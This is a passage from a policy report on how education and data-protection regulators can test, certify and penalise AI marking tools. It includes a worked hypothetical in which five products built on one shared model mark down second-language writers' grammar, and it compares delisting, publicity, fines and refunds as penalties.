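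The simplest remedy is for regulators to approve uses instead of products. A pupil record system might be approved to store marks but not to suggest them. If the supplier later added a feature that suggests marks, it would stay off until it passed a test for that use. A district can put this rule in its contract, but a regulator can apply it to every supplier, including those powerful enough to refuse a district's terms. The rule would not be a great burden, since several of the suppliers that the ICO audited already switched off non-essential functions by default.

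Free public chatbots are harder to control because an education regulator has no approval to withdraw. Regulators with power over the developer are better placed to act. The ICO is already studying how general-purpose and companion chatbots personalise their answers. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. A student with a free account is a consumer, so a false promise of unbiased feedback could lead to a fine.

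An education regulator can also test public chatbots without the developers' cooperation, because anyone can open an account. It could publish a yearly comparison of how the main chatbots comment on the same essays when the students are described differently. The developers' terms may restrict automated testing, so a law allowing regulators and approved researchers to do it would help. Schools can reduce the problem further by offering a tool that has passed a test and not counting marks from unapproved chatbots.

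### Too few inspectors and too many rulebooks

Schools Week reports a government estimate of up to 1,200 active education technology businesses in England. The ICO audited 28 companies over two years. Auditing 1,200 at that pace would take about 86 years, though this exaggerates the problem because the ICO chose suppliers whose products most schools use. The regulator has also been through an unsettled period. Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* reports that John Edwards resigned as Information Commissioner in June 2026, while a new board-run body was replacing the office.

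A regulator with few staff should start with the tools that mark the most students' work, and add a few small suppliers at random so that none of them can assume it won't be checked. It should automate tests where it can, such as submitting 500 pairs of essays to a marking tool, so that inspectors can spend their time on the tools that fail. In New York, checking 32 companies by hand missed most of the possible breaches, so hiring more people to do the same kind of check would not have solved the problem.

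Schools could also do more of the first checks. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*, the ICO plans to publish a resource to help small firms and public bodies check off-the-shelf AI tools before buying them. The resource will cover data protection, but a ministry could add the questions on error rates by group.

Suppliers that sell in several places face different rules, though many of these are compatible. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use and has banned discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer could comply with both this law and New York City's by auditing its tool, correcting any unjustified gap, and publishing the results and the notice. Education authorities could make compliance easier by agreeing on one test and one format for the results. Each could then apply its own limit to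 the same numbers.

Legal requirements sometimes conflict between countries. In the United States, a supplier that closed a gap between groups by adding marks for students of one national origin could be accused of intentional discrimination, while in Britain a supplier's customers could face claims if the gap remained. Correcting the tool so that it marks the geography accurately in every essay, regardless of who wrote it, is safe in both countries. Regulators should therefore require corrections of that kind and refuse adjustments based on group labels.

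### One fault in five products

Suppose a regulator suspects that other tools besides the geography marker take marks off for grammar. It chooses five marking products that run on the same rented model. It collects 500 essays by second-language writers and has a language specialist correct the grammar in a copy of each. Teachers confirm that both versions of every essay deserve the same mark for geography. The regulator then submits both versions to all five products and compares the marks out of 20. It has already announced a limit of 0.4 marks for the average gap, in either direction.

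All five products fail. The regulator then runs two controls to find where the fault comes from. It gives the essays directly to the shared model with a short, neutral marking instruction, and the corrected versions gain 1.0 mark on average. It also gives them to a product built on a different model, where the gap is 0.1. The essays are therefore not causing the gap, and the shared model probably is. The seven sets of tests produce 7,000 marks. One marking study paid 11 cents for each piece of work, and at that rate the marks would cost about $770. The teachers' time would cost more.

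The regulator sends each supplier its results on the same day and gives all of them 30 days. Schools may not use a product's marks for grades until it passes. The table shows what might happen next.

| Product | Average gap at first | Supplier's repair | Average gap on new essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | New marking instructions | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | New marking instructions | 0.3 |
| C | 1.0 | Different model | 0.1 |
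| D | 0.6 | New marking instructions | 0.1 |
| E | 1.2 | None by the deadline | 1.2 |

If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error with 500 essays would be about 0.07 marks, so A to D clearly pass the second test.

Supplier E had ways to prevent the harm, even if the fault is in the model and only the developer can remove it, as the supplier says. The table shows that product D, which uses the same model, had half of E's gap even before the test, and that A and B closed most of theirs by rewriting their instructions. The regulator delists product E and publishes the results for all five products, including the repairs.

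If the regulator had acted only against the first product it happened to test, which would have been simpler, schools might have switched to one of the other four and kept the same fault, while only the first supplier paid for a repair. Treating all five suppliers alike also protects the regulator from a claim that it singled out one company.

The regulator should then take its evidence to the model's developer. It has no power to order a change, but five of the developer's customers have products with a documented fault, and the developer probably has other customers whose products nobody has tested. The data protection authority may have more influence. The ICO's agreements with ten developers suggest this, although they covered transparency, people's rights and data safeguards, not bias. The regulator can look for the untested products in the lists of subcontractors that data protection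 law requires suppliers to keep, which should name the developer.

A correction by the developer can cause a new problem if suppliers have already made their own. Suppliers A, B and D have told their products to overlook grammar. If the developer then trains the model to overlook it too, the two corrections might add up, and the tools might start to reward the uncorrected essays. Every product on the new version needs another test, including product C if it has moved back to the original model.

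Students also need their old marks corrected. Schools can't re-mark everything, so they should start with work in the suppliers' logs that still counts towards a grade and is within two marks of a grade boundary.

If the regulator treats a supplier that reports bias in its own tool the same as one that hides it, suppliers have a reason not to look for it. The regulator could wait to publish a self-reported fault until the supplier has fixed it, and let schools keep using the tool in the meantime if teachers mark the affected students' work. It should not offer these terms to a supplier that reports a fault only after an inspector has found it.

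### Comparing the penalties

The table compares the main penalties. In it, "education regulator" means a ministry or similar body that approves or certifies tools but has no special powers over technology companies.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Effect on the supplier | Can an education regulator do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting, or loss of a certificate | Whoever runs the list | Severe if schools must buy from the list, slight if they need not | Yes |
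| Publicity | Anyone with sound test results | Depends on how easily schools can switch | Yes, for its own tests |
| Contract termination | The school or district that signed | Severe for a small company if many schools leave | No, but it can tell schools to include the clause |
| Fine | Data protection, market surveillance and some consumer authorities | Often small for a small company, potentially large for a big one | No, unless a law gives it the power |
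| Refund | The customer under its contract, or a court | Depends on the contract | No |

Fines may be the weakest penalty for a small supplier. Suppose 300 schools each pay £2,000 a year for a marking tool, giving the supplier a turnover of £600,000. A fine of 3%, the most that the EU AI Act allows for a company of that size in most cases, would be £18,000. If a quarter of the schools left, the supplier would lose £150,000 a year. The reverse is true for a company like Google, because schools provide a tiny part of its income, while 3% of its parent company's turnover is billions of dollars. Regulators that can only delist products therefore have the least influence over the largest suppliers.

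There is some evidence that publicity leads suppliers to improve their products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up an earlier study that had named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii because their software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. All three released new versions with smaller gaps. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, still misjudged the sex of about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. Other factors could explain the difference, but it is a reason to doubt that anonymous reports like the ICO's put much pressure on any one company. A regulator that names products should let suppliers see the results first and point out errors, since a mistaken report could ruin a small company.

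Delisting needs the most care because it also affects schools. If a ministry withdraws approval of a marking tool in the middle of exam season, teachers have to take over the marking at once. The ministry can usually suspend only the biased use, such as marking for grades, and leave the rest of the product running until the end of term. Refunds help schools pay for replacement marking if the supplier, unlike AllHere, still has money to return. Holding back part of the payment until the tool passes its yearly test is safer than relying on refunds.

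Some education regulators can already impose fines, but not on the suppliers of AI tools. Ofqual can fine an exam board and the Office for Students can fine a university, and each would have to rely on that institution to put pressure on the supplier. England's ministry could instead send its test results to the ICO, which can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO would have to show that the bias breached data protection law, since it can't fine a company for failing the ministry's standard.
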